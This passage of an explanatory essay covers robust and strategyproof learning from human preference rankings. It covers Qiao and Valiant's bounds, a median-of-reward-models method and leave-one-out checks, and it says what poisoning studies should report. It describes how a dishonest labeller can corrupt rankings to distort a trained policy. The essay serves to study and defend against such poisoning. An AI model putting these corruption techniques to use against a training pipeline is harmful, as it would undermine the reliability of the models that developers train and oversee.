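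This is because averages over many samples vary little. An honest labeller's average over 830 rankings should be close to the true average, so a dishonest labeller who wants to blend in can distort their own average only slightly. In a single ranking, a much larger distortion can look like an ordinary mistake.

These results assume honest sources are alike, but labellers often have different tastes. Qiao and Valiant allow each honest source to differ from the target by up to η, and no method can then guarantee an error below 2η plus a term of order ε/√m. Collecting more rankings per person doesn't reduce the 2η term. Their main algorithm's guarantee also covers only malicious shares below 1 in 900, although they say this limit can be relaxed slightly. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends the approach to classification.

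The theory fits better when each group is a labeller than when each group is a single ranking, because it assumes that the samples within a group are independent. That is plausible for 830 rankings of different prompts but false for the 36 pairs in one ranking.

### A median over labellers

A labeller may also misreport preferences to get a model that suits them, without wanting to damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one such labeller can make an existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy in the worst case. In the paper's example, the labeller distorts the trained policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

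If a method ensures that no labeller can ever gain by lying, then in the worst case it provably achieves at most 1/K of the best possible average satisfaction among K labellers. For 40 labellers, that is at most 2.5 per cent.

The proposed method leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward model to each labeller's comparisons and takes the median of each parameter, with an allowance for uncertainty. One labeller can move the mean of 40 values as far as they like by reporting an extreme enough value, but can move the median only as far as the neighbouring values.

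The method needs a lot of data from each labeller. One term in its error bound grows as K√(d/n), where K is the number of labellers, d is the number of features in a linear reward model and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. With 40 labellers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this term is below 1 only if each labeller supplies more than 1,600 comparisons per feature. At that rate, 8,300 comparisons each are enough for about five features. The bound may be pessimistic, but fitting a separate neural reward model to each labeller's 830 rankings would still be difficult.

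A less demanding use of the same idea is to leave out one labeller at a time, retrain, and measure how much the scores change. Ouyang and colleagues held out labellers only in groups. Leaving them out one at a time would take about 40 training runs, but would show whether the model depends heavily on any one person.

### What a study should report

A single poison rate can't be converted between units without further details. A study that corrupts rankings should give:

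- the number of corrupted rankings and the total number of rankings
- the length of the lists, separately for corrupted and honest rankings if they differ
- the average Kendall distance between the corrupted rankings and the honest ones, and the kind of reordering, since burying and promoting a response can flip equally many pairs
- the rule for breaking rankings into pairs, including what happens to ties
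- the loss, and whether it weights pairs, choices or rankings equally
- the number of labellers, how many of them were dishonest, and how many rankings each one supplied

We don't know which responses the researchers promoted in the UltraFeedback experiment, so top-rank corruption of every ranking could have flipped anywhere from 17 to 50 per cent of the pairs.

A full report on the labeller at the start of this section would need only a few facts. One of 40 labellers moved the worst response to the top in all 830 of their rankings of nine responses, out of 33,207 rankings of that length. The average Kendall distance was 8 out of 36, and the developer trained on all pairs with the averaged loss. A reader can work out all four shares in the first table from these facts.
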